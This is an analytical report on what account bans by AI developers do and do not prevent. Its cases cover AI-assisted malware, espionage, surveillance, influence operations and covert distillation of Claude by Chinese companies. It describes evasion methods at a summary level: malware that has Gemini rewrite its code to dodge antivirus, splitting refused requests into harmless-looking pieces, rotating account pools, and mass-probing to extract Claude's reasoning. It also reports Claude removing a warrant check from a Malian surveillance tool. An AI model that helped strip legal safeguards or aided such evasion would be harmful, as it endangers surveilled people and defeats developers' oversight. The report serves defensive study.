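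Other malware would lose less from a ban. PROMPTFLUX uses Gemini to disguise itself, and one version is meant to have Gemini rewrite its entire source code every hour so that antivirus software won't recognise it. The prompt includes an instruction to keep the API key in the new version, so every rewritten copy depends on the same key. If Google disables that key, the copies stop changing. A signature, the pattern antivirus software uses to recognise a known file, should then keep catching any copy it already matches. The copies could still spread to USB sticks and shared drives.

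Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTFLUX, but the malware was still experimental, and Google saw no sign that it could yet compromise a victim's device or network. If this protected anyone, it was probably future victims.

Attackers can also plan for the loss of a key. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described PROMPTSPY, a backdoor for Android phones that sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen and gets back the next tap or swipe. It starts with a built-in Gemini key, but its operators can send it a new one through the channel they use to control the phone. Disabling the first key therefore interrupts its access to Gemini only until the operators notice and replace the key. PROMPTSPY doesn't appear to need Gemini for two of its other functions: recording PINs and lock patterns, and blocking taps on the uninstall button with an invisible layer.

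CLOSEDQUORUM, a malicious program for Windows, spreads the risk of a ban over four providers. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026), it has DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini vote on its next step from a fixed menu, such as stealing data or ensuring it survives a restart. It follows the majority, so the attacker doesn't need a server to send it orders. Defenders usually look for such servers and block them.

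The design takes that option away from defenders and gives some of it to the AI companies. If all four companies cut the program off, it would have no model to choose its next step, but if only Google did, it could presumably continue with the other three models. Researchers at Cisco Talos, who found the program, worked from a copy with placeholder keys and never saw it attack a real target.

Attackers sometimes use the victim's AI account, so they may have no account of their own to ban. QUIETVAULT, for example, steals programmers' credentials for GitHub and NPM, two services for storing and sharing code, then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets.

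Closing accounts one at a time achieves little against an intruder who has taken over a company's cloud account and can create more. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, Google found one such intruder who kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts to run expensive models at the victim's cost. To stop this, the company has to get the intruder out of its systems.

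### Tools that need constant revision

Spies and criminals have long had to rebuild their custom malware once security companies learn to recognise it, which takes time and skill. GTG-20006 handed much of this work to AI agents, which rewrote its malware after each detection. Anthropic says its evidence is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group.

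GTG-20006 had two families of Windows malware, a kit for attacking phones, a tool for stealing saved browser passwords and a platform for imitating government organisations. Once no security product flagged a new version of the malware, it went onto disposable servers for the next victims to download. The human operator mainly stepped in to adjust the written instructions the agents followed.

The group used these tools to export mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components and to steal the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days taking the system apart, and recovered the parts list, the suppliers and details of an unannounced product. It also used them to steal more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

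The group also reached some targets through hotels. It broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi and redirected guests' connections to its own servers, where it used fake prompts to try to get them to install malware. It was particularly interested in people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers.

Losing access to Claude affects each part of this operation differently:

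| Part of the operation | What the group loses | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | Agents that rebuild it after each detection | The latest working versions and the servers that deliver them |
| Phishing | Agents that register domains, set up servers and send emails | Its existing domains, servers and phishing platform |
| Access to victims | Agents that run commands and move through networks | Stolen passwords and tokens, and its own devices registered in victims' accounts |
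| Stolen data | Help with extracting and sorting hundreds of gigabytes | Everything it has already taken |

A ban leaves existing malware in place, so its value depends on what defenders do next. When a security company learns to recognise one of the group's tools, a person, rather than an AI agent, now has to rework it to avoid detection. State espionage groups did this for years before they had AI, so this one can presumably still manage it, but more slowly. Outsiders cannot tell how much more slowly, because Anthropic does not say how quickly the agents produced new versions. It claims only that agents reworking tools in this way can outpace defenders "at least in theory".

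The loss of speed also matters less on computers that the group has already infected. Some of its malware froze security updates, so those computers would not receive the new signatures and the group would have little need to revise its tools there. It had also scheduled jobs that automatically renewed stolen login tokens and copied victims' cloud storage. If these were ordinary scripts, they would keep running without Claude. A ban therefore probably helps existing victims less than it helps people the group has not yet attacked.

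Anthropic says it disrupted every cyber operation in its report. It does not say when it disrupted GTG-20006's operation or whether the group's tools became easier to catch afterwards.

Agents can also work in a loop to find new ways into a system. GTG-10007, a group of Chinese speakers probably living in Changsha, had agents examine the internal software of network and security appliances. The agents identified possible flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested it on copies in the group's lab and edited it until it worked. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible unknown vulnerabilities in a month. A ban stops the search and may leave unfinished exploits of little use, but finished exploits keep working until the manufacturer fixes the flaw and customers install the update.

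Weapons designers revise their work in much the same way. GTG-17001, the user who was designing an anti-torpedo weapon, used Claude to help write a technical proposal of more than 200 pages. Claude criticised each draft as a hostile expert would, and the user used the criticism in the next version. After a ban, the user keeps the latest draft but has to find other critics. A ban could have set back the missile builders in northern Yemen more if it had come just after their failed test, when they returned to Claude within hours.

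### Growth beyond what one person can manage

A ban can also keep an operation from growing. GTG-14020 was a Chinese intelligence operation that collected information on Catholic cardinals, the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong, among others. One operator ran four workstreams at once. Claude processed sources in several languages and filled in templates covering each target's China-related activities, any scandals, and anything officials could use as leverage.

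Anthropic says a unit of this kind had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. Losing the model could hurt this office more than it would have hurt the larger unit, because the analysts who might have taken over the work are gone. If the office has to hire and train people again, even a fairly short interruption could reduce its output for some time.

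The operator behind GTG-14010, an operation that tried to recruit informants in Syria, knew no Arabic and relied on Claude to communicate. Claude drafted messages in the Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the wording for mistakes in dialect and military terms. A ban in the middle of a conversation would leave the operator unable to read the next reply without another translator. Ordinary translation software might be enough to understand the reply, but a clumsy answer written with it could give the operator away.

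Other operations used the model to expand into more places. The French advertising agency behind GTG-54002 used one Claude account to produce articles for its fake news sites in about 20 languages. Claude could rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Closing the account prevents new articles and makes it harder to add another language. But the sites seem to have had few real readers, so stopping another thousand articles might not have prevented much harm.

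The French-speaking activist tracked as GTG-50029, who attacked political parties and media outlets, used Claude to manage agents that scouted targets, reviewed code and checked findings from other AI models. This helped one person work on 42 targets. If he had lost access partway through and found no other model, he would have had to choose which remaining targets were worth attacking by hand.

How much a ban sets back such an attacker depends on his own skill. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told Hindustan Times that attackers mostly still go after known weaknesses that nobody has fixed, but much faster and at a larger scale. If that is right, a banned attacker still knows how to break in and can continue, but only as fast as one person can work.

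But some attackers may not know how to continue without the model. Anthropic found that people who give agents only a general goal, such as taking data from a list of companies, often don't understand the systems they are attacking. They rely on the agents to work out each system and write the code. A ban deprives these people of skills as well as speed, at least until they find another model. The companies' reports don't show how many attackers fall into this group. Anthropic's statements that one person did the work of a team are its own judgements, as it did not run the same campaigns without AI for comparison.

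### A rough calculation

A simple formula can illustrate how a ban affects an operation that needs a steady supply of new output, though it doesn't estimate what any real ban achieved. Suppose a user gets *v* outputs a day from a model and loses access after *t* days. The user then spends *g* days without access and replaces a share *q* of the missing output by other means, such as another model or hired writers.

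- Output already delivered = *v* × *t*
- Output prevented = *v* × (1 − *q*) × *g*

GTG-15001 produced about 2.36 million messages in 14 days, so *v* is about 169,000 messages a day. If the studio had gone ten days without Claude and found no substitute, the ban would have prevented about 1.7 million messages. If it had replaced 80 per cent of that output, the ban would have prevented only about 0.34 million, or two days' worth. In both cases, the ban would not have affected the 2.36 million messages already sent. The ten days and the 80 per cent are invented, and real users differ widely in how soon they return and how easily they switch.

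The amount a ban prevents does not depend on *t*. If the studio would return after ten days regardless, banning it a week sooner would only make the ten quiet days start a week earlier. An earlier ban lowers the total if it makes the studio stay away longer or give up. This result is less encouraging than it may seem for developers that work hard to detect misuse quickly but can't keep banned users out.

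The formula also assumes that *v* stays the same, so it underestimates what a ban prevents when an operation is still growing. A new network of fake news sites might publish 10 articles on its first day and 20 on its second, raising its daily output by 10 each day for as long as it has the model. Without a ban, it would publish 50,500 articles by day 100. If a ban stopped it for ten days after day 20 and it then resumed growing from its day 20 output, it would publish 40,950, or 9,550 fewer. The formula gives only 2,000 using day 20's output of 200, because it leaves out the growth that the network lost.

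Counting outputs also treats them as equally harmful. Most of the dating apps' messages were probably small talk, while a few may have persuaded someone to spend far more than they could afford. A ten-day silence might also lead users to delete the app, and the ban would then protect them from more than the missing messages. An attacker who needs one working exploit may get it from a single output. If he already has it, counting the further answers a ban prevents is a poor way to judge the harm he can still do.

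## What a ban leaves in the user's hands

A banned user who already has what he needs from a model can carry on without it. He may have a program already running, tools for future work, videos queued for posting, or customers who have bought his product. Stopping these is usually up to someone other than the developer, such as a web host, an antivirus company or the police, and sometimes nobody is both able and willing to do it.

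### Why the developer can't take an answer back

Once a user has saved an answer, he has a copy on his own computer, and the developer may have another in its records. Deleting the conversation removes only the developer's copy. This can make things worse, because investigators lose the best evidence of what the user has.

Changing the model doesn't help either. A developer can update a model so that it refuses a request it used to answer, or roll it back to an earlier version, but both affect only future answers. A script that Claude wrote in March is an ordinary file, so it still runs in June even if Anthropic has since retired that version of Claude. Similarly, a company that has collected a model's answers to train its own model can keep using them.

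A coding agent can save its work directly on the user's computer, so the user doesn't even have to copy it. According to Anthropic, GTG-27005, the freelancers writing software for attack drones, had Claude Code save its work into their project files. An AI developer that discovers such a project a day later can stop further edits, but it ordinarily has no way to undo the earlier ones on the user's computer.

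Work that stays on the developer's servers is an exception. GTG-14022, the Chinese "public opinion monitoring" operation, produced its briefings in Claude's code execution environment, where the model can run programs on machines the user doesn't control. Closing the account ends the group's access to that environment. The group presumably still has the briefings it downloaded and any copy it saved of its operating manual.

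### Finished software

A single Claude subscriber in Mali built a national surveillance platform called Lakana 360, using Claude for most of the engineering. The platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. Anthropic tracks the subscriber as GTG-50027 and thinks this was probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, who worked with the state intelligence service.

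Lakana 360 collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise the same voice on different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption or a VPN, infer when people are meeting in secret, and match people against the national biometric registry.

One component uses a language model to write an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from this component, so the warrant check is off by default and the system keeps the data indefinitely.

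The dossier service needs a new answer from the language model for every phone number, but a ban can't cut it off because the intelligence service runs the model on its own premises and the requests never reach Anthropic. Anthropic banned the consultant's account and says that this disrupted the design work but not the deployed platform.

Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), published on 10 September, the same day as Anthropic's report, also describes a lone consultant building Lakana 360. It relays Anthropic's findings, so it doesn't independently confirm the platform's reach. Anthropic does not link the platform to any particular arrest, but it cites the US State Department and Human Rights Watch, which have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and members of civil society. The authorities for whom the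 consultant built the platform are best placed to switch it off.

A Chinese defence researcher whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-17002 developed 12 versions of a suite for planning electronic warfare with Claude's help and connected it to a model on his own internal network. A ban would prevent Claude from helping him develop the suite further, but he too could keep using the software he already had.

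#### The Iranian browser extension

GTG-34007 consisted of two linked units that Anthropic associates with Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies. Anthropic banned all 16 Claude accounts the units operated. By then, one unit, based in Qom, had deployed a malicious Firefox extension disguised as a tool for showing prayer times. A member of the unit used it to collect people's identities in bulk from major social networks.

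The Qom unit also used Claude to build programs that unmasked users of a messaging service and found the person behind a phone number, and to make a fake page for stealing national ID details. These are ordinary programs, so they probably don't need Claude once they work.

Both units logged what they collected in Arman, a central case-management system. A person's file in Arman includes their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab labelled "action". The second unit belonged to an organisation that claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. It used Claude to build a web interface for Arman and to analyse 155,216 tweets, from which it picked 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. The list is short enough that the unit can keep monitoring those accounts without AI.

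Mozilla, which makes Firefox, can remotely block extensions it considers malicious. A block would help most if the unit depended on other people installing the extension. If its members ran it in their own browsers, they could probably get around it. Anthropic does not say whether Mozilla took any action.

#### Software that loses some of its functions

A ban can also disable part of a finished system. Anthropic traced GTG-84005 to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that used Claude to build an election manipulation platform aimed mainly at Malaysia. The platform combined census data and millions of voter records, covering all 222 parliamentary constituencies, with about 1,000 fake accounts on X. Its software spent a while making new accounts look real before using them, and regularly changed their IP addresses.

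Another part of the platform copied real Malaysian news, had Claude rewrite it several times and published the result on a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse. Without Claude, the rewriting stops unless the company connects another model. The voter database and the software that manages the fake accounts should keep working.

### Tools and know-how

Some banned users keep tools for continuing an unfinished project. GTG-87001, the missile builders in northern Yemen, used Claude Code in place of software engineers on three programmes. They ran several instances at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. A ban takes away these instances, but Anthropic has evidence that the group had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline, without Claude or MATLAB, a commercial program that engineers use for calculations and simulations.

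A simulation lets engineers test a change on a computer before risking hardware. The toolkit presumably can't write the next version of the group's software, so losing Claude still matters. But if a member writes one by hand, the group can still test it with the toolkit, which no company can disable by closing an account or cancelling a licence.

This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's general statement about its weapons cases that banning every account it could link to an actor "shut down the whole operation". The bans may have ended the group's use of Claude, but the group still has its expertise, its hardware and the toolkit, and could continue the programmes with them. Anthropic has no evidence that the group has fielded a working weapon, so it is difficult to say how much progress the group could make with the toolkit.

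Users can also write down how they worked with a model. A local state security bureau in China, part of a cluster that Anthropic tracks as GTG-14021, used Claude to produce daily briefings on dissidents and civil society groups abroad. It then wrote a manual on the method for the rest of the bureau, including a prompt that tells the model to play an intelligence analyst serving the state. Officers who have never had a Claude account could follow the manual with another model, though they might have to adjust the prompts. The person running one of the influence operations was preparing a course on his workflow.

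It is less clear how much users learn themselves. Anthropic's August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report* describes North Korean workers who used false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies. About 80 per cent of their use of Claude was consistent with having a job, yet they seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally without it, so they had apparently learned very little from using it. A ban left them with the wages they had already earned, but they would probably have struggled to keep their jobs without another model.

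### Published and scheduled content

Most of GTG-54002's influence operation ran on websites and social media accounts outside Anthropic's control. LKM Company, the French advertising agency behind it, registered the domains for its fake news sites within ten weeks in mid-2025. It published Claude's articles under the names of invented journalists. It also paired each site with an account on X and used more than 250 other accounts to comment on and spread the articles.

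According to Anthropic, the agency designed the network's nearly 9,000 articles partly for search engines, putting three or four links to other pages on the same site in each article to raise the site's ranking. An article that nobody reads when it comes out can still appear months later when someone searches for, say, a mining deal in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which was the subject of 318 of the articles. A ban on the Claude account also leaves the agency with its domains, invented journalists and fake accounts, so it can still publish whatever it writes next.

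GTG-54006 set up its operation so that videos would keep appearing without new work. One person in Gaibandha, a district in northern Bangladesh, used Claude to invent news favouring the Awami League, a party out of power since an uprising in the summer of 2024. The videos targeted the party's rural supporters, particularly those with limited literacy. The operator wrote in internal communications that "no one knows the news is fake".

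The process had three steps:

1. A custom program sent requests to Claude, using 29 accounts in rotation. Each batch of answers contained 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 prompts for an image generator.
2. The operator stored the output in cloud folders and turned it into audio and video, probably using other companies' models to make the pictures.
3. A second program queued the videos for publication on YouTube, using a schedule on a separate online service.

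Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which is about 100 batches. Only the first step needs Claude, so a ban stops new stories but not videos already in the queue. Anthropic says the schedule ran at least a month ahead.

A queue of that length could hide a short ban from viewers. If the operator had a month of videos ready and lost access on 1 May, the channel could keep publishing until the end of the month while he looked for another way to produce stories. The rough calculation in the previous section counts the output a user fails to produce during a ban, so it would overstate how much the ban reduced what people saw during those weeks.

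YouTube could remove the videos, and the scheduling service could disable the program. Anthropic found matching videos on several channels and profiles across YouTube, Facebook and TikTok, but could not identify every channel that had published the operation's output. This would make it harder to remove all of it.

### Goods already sold

Banning a malware seller does not affect the copies customers already have. GTG-5004, a seller in the UK, used Claude to develop several versions of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them. The seller had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The basic program cost $400, a kit with a web console for managing victims cost $800, and a tool that hides malicious programs from antivirus software cost $1,200.

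The seller claimed the products were for education and research but advertised them to criminals. Anthropic says other cybercriminals bought them. It banned the seller's account, alerted its partners and introduced new ways to detect people who upload, modify or generate malware. It does not say how many copies the seller had sold or whether anyone had identified the buyers.

The buyers may never have used Claude, in which case Anthropic has no account to ban. Someone with the full kit can probably run an extortion campaign without the seller's help. Banning the seller's Claude account also doesn't unlock files that the ransomware has already encrypted.

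The ban could still make the products less useful over time. Claude had made it possible for the seller to enter this business, and Anthropic found that he seemed unable to write or repair the complex parts of the malware without AI. If a Windows update breaks the ransomware, he might not be able to fix it for his customers.

### Code assembled elsewhere

Sometimes the developer doesn't know exactly what a banned user still has. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a case that probably involved Russian-speaking criminal groups. The operator used several ChatGPT accounts to develop malware for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers.

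ChatGPT refused the operator's clearly malicious requests, so he asked for smaller pieces of code, such as code to read a browser's saved data and code to send files through Telegram. He worked on the same code across several conversations, and OpenAI thinks he probably combined the pieces into malware elsewhere. OpenAI notes that the pieces were not inherently malicious, and many could also be used in legitimate software.

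OpenAI disabled the accounts and shared indicators with other companies, but it could not verify anything that happened outside ChatGPT, including whether the finished malware worked or whom it had affected. Even if OpenAI could have erased the code it supplied, it wouldn't have known whether the operator could replace the missing parts.

If the operator had lost the code, he probably could have replaced at least some of it. OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave him abilities he couldn't have got from public sources, which suggests that the loss would have delayed him without necessarily preventing him from making the malware. ChatGPT's help could still have mattered, since someone who fixes his code faster can attack people sooner.

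Code can also reach other people's computers before investigators can realistically act. In August 2025, Anthropic described a Russian-speaking developer whose malware appeared on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude generating the code. The files were uploaded from Russia, Ukraine and the UK, which may mean the malware had already reached victims. VirusTotal checks suspicious files with many antivirus products and shares samples with security companies, so the uploads also gave defenders an early chance to recognise the malware.

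### How long the harm lasts

An output is irrecoverable if nobody can be sure of deleting every copy, and lastingly harmful if the remaining copies can still hurt someone. Almost anything a user has saved is irrecoverable, but much of it stops being harmful, sometimes within days.

#### Ageing software and stolen data

Malware tends to become less useful as defenders learn to recognise it. The ransomware seller's most expensive product, a $1,200 tool for disguising programs, probably became less useful the fastest, because its value depended on antivirus companies not recognising the disguise. The basic encryption could keep working for years on computers whose owners don't install updates or keep backups.

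Lakana 360 will also need maintenance, because it relies on three mobile networks and several state registries, and someone will have to adapt it when a network changes its equipment or record format. The consultant has lost access to Claude for that work, but a national intelligence service can hire programmers, and it can still read the call records it has already collected.

A software update can stop an exploit from working on a site without removing an attacker who has already used it there. GTG-50029, the French-speaking activist, used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites. According to Anthropic, the attack worked on at least four sites. He also installed software that captured passwords and tampered with a victim's backups, so that restoring the site from them would infect it again. To get rid of him, the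 victim would need a clean backup as well as an update that fixes the flaw.

Parts of the same document can go out of date at different rates. An Iranian user whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-30005 had Claude compile handbooks on US naval forces from public sources. The handbooks' information on ship positions goes out of date quickly, but their list of US personnel, taken from the captions of military photographs, could stay useful for much longer.

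Stolen personal data can remain harmful for decades. In another case from Anthropic's August 2025 report, a criminal used Claude Code in a data theft campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. He stole data that included patient information and social security numbers, and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Patients can't change their medical history the way they can change a stolen password. Even if the criminal promises to delete the data after payment, the victims can't check whether he kept a copy.

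#### Posts that disappear or find no audience

Propaganda is often easier to take offline than to delete from the operator's computer. The 70 sites run by LKM Company shared a single hosting setup, so the host could take them all down together. Readers would no longer find the articles at those addresses, but the agency would still have copies.

Material is less likely to come down when its publisher controls the outlet. RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency, carried material from the former Sputnik Moldova editor who used Claude, and other pro-Kremlin publications reprinted it. An objection from Anthropic gives them little reason to take it down. A radio broadcast is even harder to withdraw because people have already heard it.

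Much propaganda also fails to find an audience. Anthropic says that most of the influence content it discovered drew little or no authentic engagement, and that the widest reach came through state-run radio and television. The operator who mass-produced political tweets in Kenya had Claude write them in batches of 50. Anthropic placed the operation in Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale, and found that it had failed to reach or influence real people, so the tweets may stay online for years without doing any harm.

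Audience size can be a misleading measure of an operation's effect when the operation is aimed at a few important people. One user, whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, had Claude ghost-write testimony about the war in Sudan for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. The user used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation so that the testimony would seem to come from independent local witnesses. Anthropic describes the testimony in its overview as delivered in a live session, but says in its account of the case that it cannot confirm the testimony reached its intended audience. If diplomats heard and believed it, deleting the text afterwards would not change their minds.

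A later ban can't undo lasting harm, so a refusal matters most when the output could remain useful for years. In the Iranian case, Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software. This is understandable, since a request for help with a browser extension looks much more ordinary than one for propaganda. But the extension let the unit in Qom collect people's identities, while the propaganda might have gone unread.

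## Bans against copying a model's answers to train another

A company that collects enough of a model's answers can train its own model on them, which is called distillation. Distillation is often legitimate, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ban accounts that distill their models without permission. A ban stops the company from collecting more answers, but anything the new model has already learned from earlier ones stays in its parameters.

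### How distillation works

Distillation trains a student model, usually a weaker one, on the answers of a strong teacher model. Engineers send the teacher many prompts and save its answers. They then adjust the student's parameters to make it more likely to give the same answers to the same prompts. For each word (or part of a word) in the teacher's answer, they try to reduce −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the student gives to that word. When *p* rises from 0.02 to 0.5, −log *p* falls from about 3.9 to 0.7. After many examples, the student also gets better at prompts that the teacher never answered.

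An answer that includes the teacher's reasoning is especially useful because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. The student can then improve through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts hard problems and gets a reward for solving them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes how the two kinds of training reinforce each other. A student that has learned from good examples solves more problems, so it has more successes to learn from in the next round.

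Distillation is legitimate when the developer of the original model does it or allows it. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and Google's cloud business offers distillation to customers. Anthropic has seen improvements from distilling its own models, according to an interview with Jacob Klein in NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*.

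Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" only for covert, industrial-scale campaigns, and says that fake accounts and stolen API keys typically make them possible. Google's terms of service prohibit distilling Gemini without permission at any scale. Distillation works the same way whether or not the model's developer has agreed to it. Investigators look for thousands of similar requests from coordinated accounts.

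### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese AI developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric and used the grades as rewards for reinforcement learning. It also had Claude write alternatives to politically sensitive questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

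Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. That month, OpenAI also complained to a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' answers, according to Just Security.

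Google Threat Intelligence Group had described the same problem on 12 February, calling it "model extraction". It attributed the attempts on Gemini to private companies and researchers around the world, and said it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. In one campaign, someone sent over 100,000 prompts, apparently to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems detected the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning, so at least some of the defence worked before the answers left its servers.

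By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies. It gave totals for five of them, but the totals cover very different periods. The daily averages below are calculated from its figures.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
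| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was about 80 times the figure Anthropic gave for it in February. Better detection may explain some of that increase, but Anthropic's public accusation in February and the bans that followed evidently did not keep DeepSeek away.

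Moonshot used Claude to serve its customers as well as to train its models. In one ten-day period, it used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to forward to Claude almost 300,000 requests meant for its own model, Kimi. It passed off Claude's answers as Kimi's and saved at least some of them for training.

DeepSeek also forwarded some of its customers' requests. The phone maker Xiaomi sent its customers' past conversations with its MiMo models to Claude and used the results as training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi had extended a free trial of one model to attract developers whose conversations it could use this way. Most of the requests to Claude began as the trial was ending. If Anthropic had banned Xiaomi then, Xiaomi would still have had the conversations and could have sent them to another company's model.

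Distillation can put the copying company's own customers at risk. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi passed their customers' data to an American company, and in DeepSeek's case the data included live passwords for a Russian government database. Google said in February that distillation does not typically put ordinary users at risk, which may be true for users of the model being copied.

### Alibaba's two pools of accounts

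Anthropic says operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and technology company, ran the largest distillation attack it has measured. The operators collected answers and reasoning from two versions of Claude Opus, mostly on software engineering and long tasks for AI agents. Anthropic says they turned these transcripts into training data for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, and distilled Claude's capabilities into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

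At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or at most about 860 per account, so closing one account would have made almost no difference. Anthropic instead banned an entire pool of nearly 5,000 accounts disguised with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through people's homes. Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that the companies used the same resellers.

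Anthropic had already reported the campaign to two US senators in a letter dated 10 June. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, the letter gave lower figures of 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's September report does not explain how these figures fit with the later ones. If Anthropic counted exchanges the same way both times, at least 122 million of the 151 million came after 5 June. That would be about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the average in the letter. But investigators may also have found earlier traffic that they had missed.

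Alibaba also used Claude to help build infrastructure for developing its own models, including reinforcement learning environments, and it can keep using that infrastructure after a ban.

### What a ban one week earlier could have prevented

If Anthropic had shut Alibaba out one week earlier, while the campaign was running at its peak rate of 3 million exchanges a day, it would have prevented up to 21 million exchanges, or about 14 per cent of the total. Alibaba would still have had around 130 million exchanges, roughly eight times as many as Anthropic attributed to all three companies in February.

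The figure of 21 million is right only if Alibaba had no other way to reach Claude that week and did not make up for the lost time later. But Alibaba had a second pool. If that pool had replaced 90 per cent of the traffic, an earlier ban on the first would have prevented only about 2.1 million exchanges. If the second pool had taken over completely after a day's interruption, the ban would have prevented 3 million. Anthropic does not say when it banned the first pool or how long the switch took, so it is unclear which estimate is closer to what happened.

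The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much the student model learns. Anthropic found in its research that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. If so, Alibaba may have had more than enough exchanges before the last 21 million, which probably repeated much of what Qwen had learned from the earlier ones.

A week of access could matter more just after a better teacher model is released. MiniMax's quick switch to the new version of Claude suggests that it expected to get something from that version that it couldn't get from the old one. A ban in those first days would have denied MiniMax answers it didn't already have. The stage of the student model's training also matters, because answers that arrive after the student is released can only help a later update or its successor.

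### Why the copy outlasts the ban

Anyone who has saved a model's answers can sell them. SenseTime, another of the seven companies, bought transcripts from vendors who had got them from third-party apps and services that people used to access Claude. Those people may not have known that anyone was keeping their prompts. A buyer can train on these transcripts without a Claude account, so there may be no account to ban. However, SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software and run its training.

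According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the service exists to collect answers for training. If so, customers are paying MiniMax for access while also supplying its training data.

Deleting the transcripts after a student has trained on them does not undo the changes to its parameters. To undo them, the student's developer would have to return to an earlier version or train again without the transcripts, and only that developer can do either. If the developer has published the student as an open-weight model, it can't withdraw the copies that other people have downloaded.

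A student model trained on a teacher model's answers does not gain the teacher's safeguards along with its capabilities. Anthropic runs classifiers on requests to Claude and investigates suspicious accounts, but copying Claude's answers does not copy these protections. Claude's refusals could in principle teach a student to refuse too, but a company that wants capable answers has little reason to keep refusals in its training data. Someone banned from Claude for trying to build malware might therefore get help from a student of Claude, unless the student's developer has added its own protections.

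Even if a company blocks dangerous answers, a model trained on its other answers may still be dangerous. Anthropic says its research shows that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even if the collected exchanges contain little about either, because general reasoning carries over to other subjects. Anthropic gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how large the effect is.

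The US government has described a different risk. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, warned in an April White House memo that distillation could remove guardrails that keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". Politically slanted answers are a much less immediate danger than help with a biological weapon.

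### Making each answer less useful

Developers can't take an answer back, so they have started to limit what someone can learn from it. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning before responding, and Gemini typically does the same. A summary may show roughly how the model reached its conclusion, but it leaves out many of the steps that would be useful for training. Google says it also has defences that can make a model trained on Gemini's answers perform worse, but it doesn't explain how they work.

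Unlike a ban, these measures also affect accounts that investigators have not found. But they hurt honest users too. A programmer who can see only a summary has less information about why a model made a mistake. And developers can't remove everything useful for training from an answer, because people pay for working code and correct analysis, and another model can be trained on both.

Determined users can also look for gaps in a model's defences. One company tested more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to get at Claude's reasoning. Anthropic says the vast majority failed, but the company that sent them then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A defence that stops nearly every attempt can still fail if users find the few that work and repeat them. Anthropic has since added further protections, including one in Claude Fable 5.1 for the reasoning in longer conversations.

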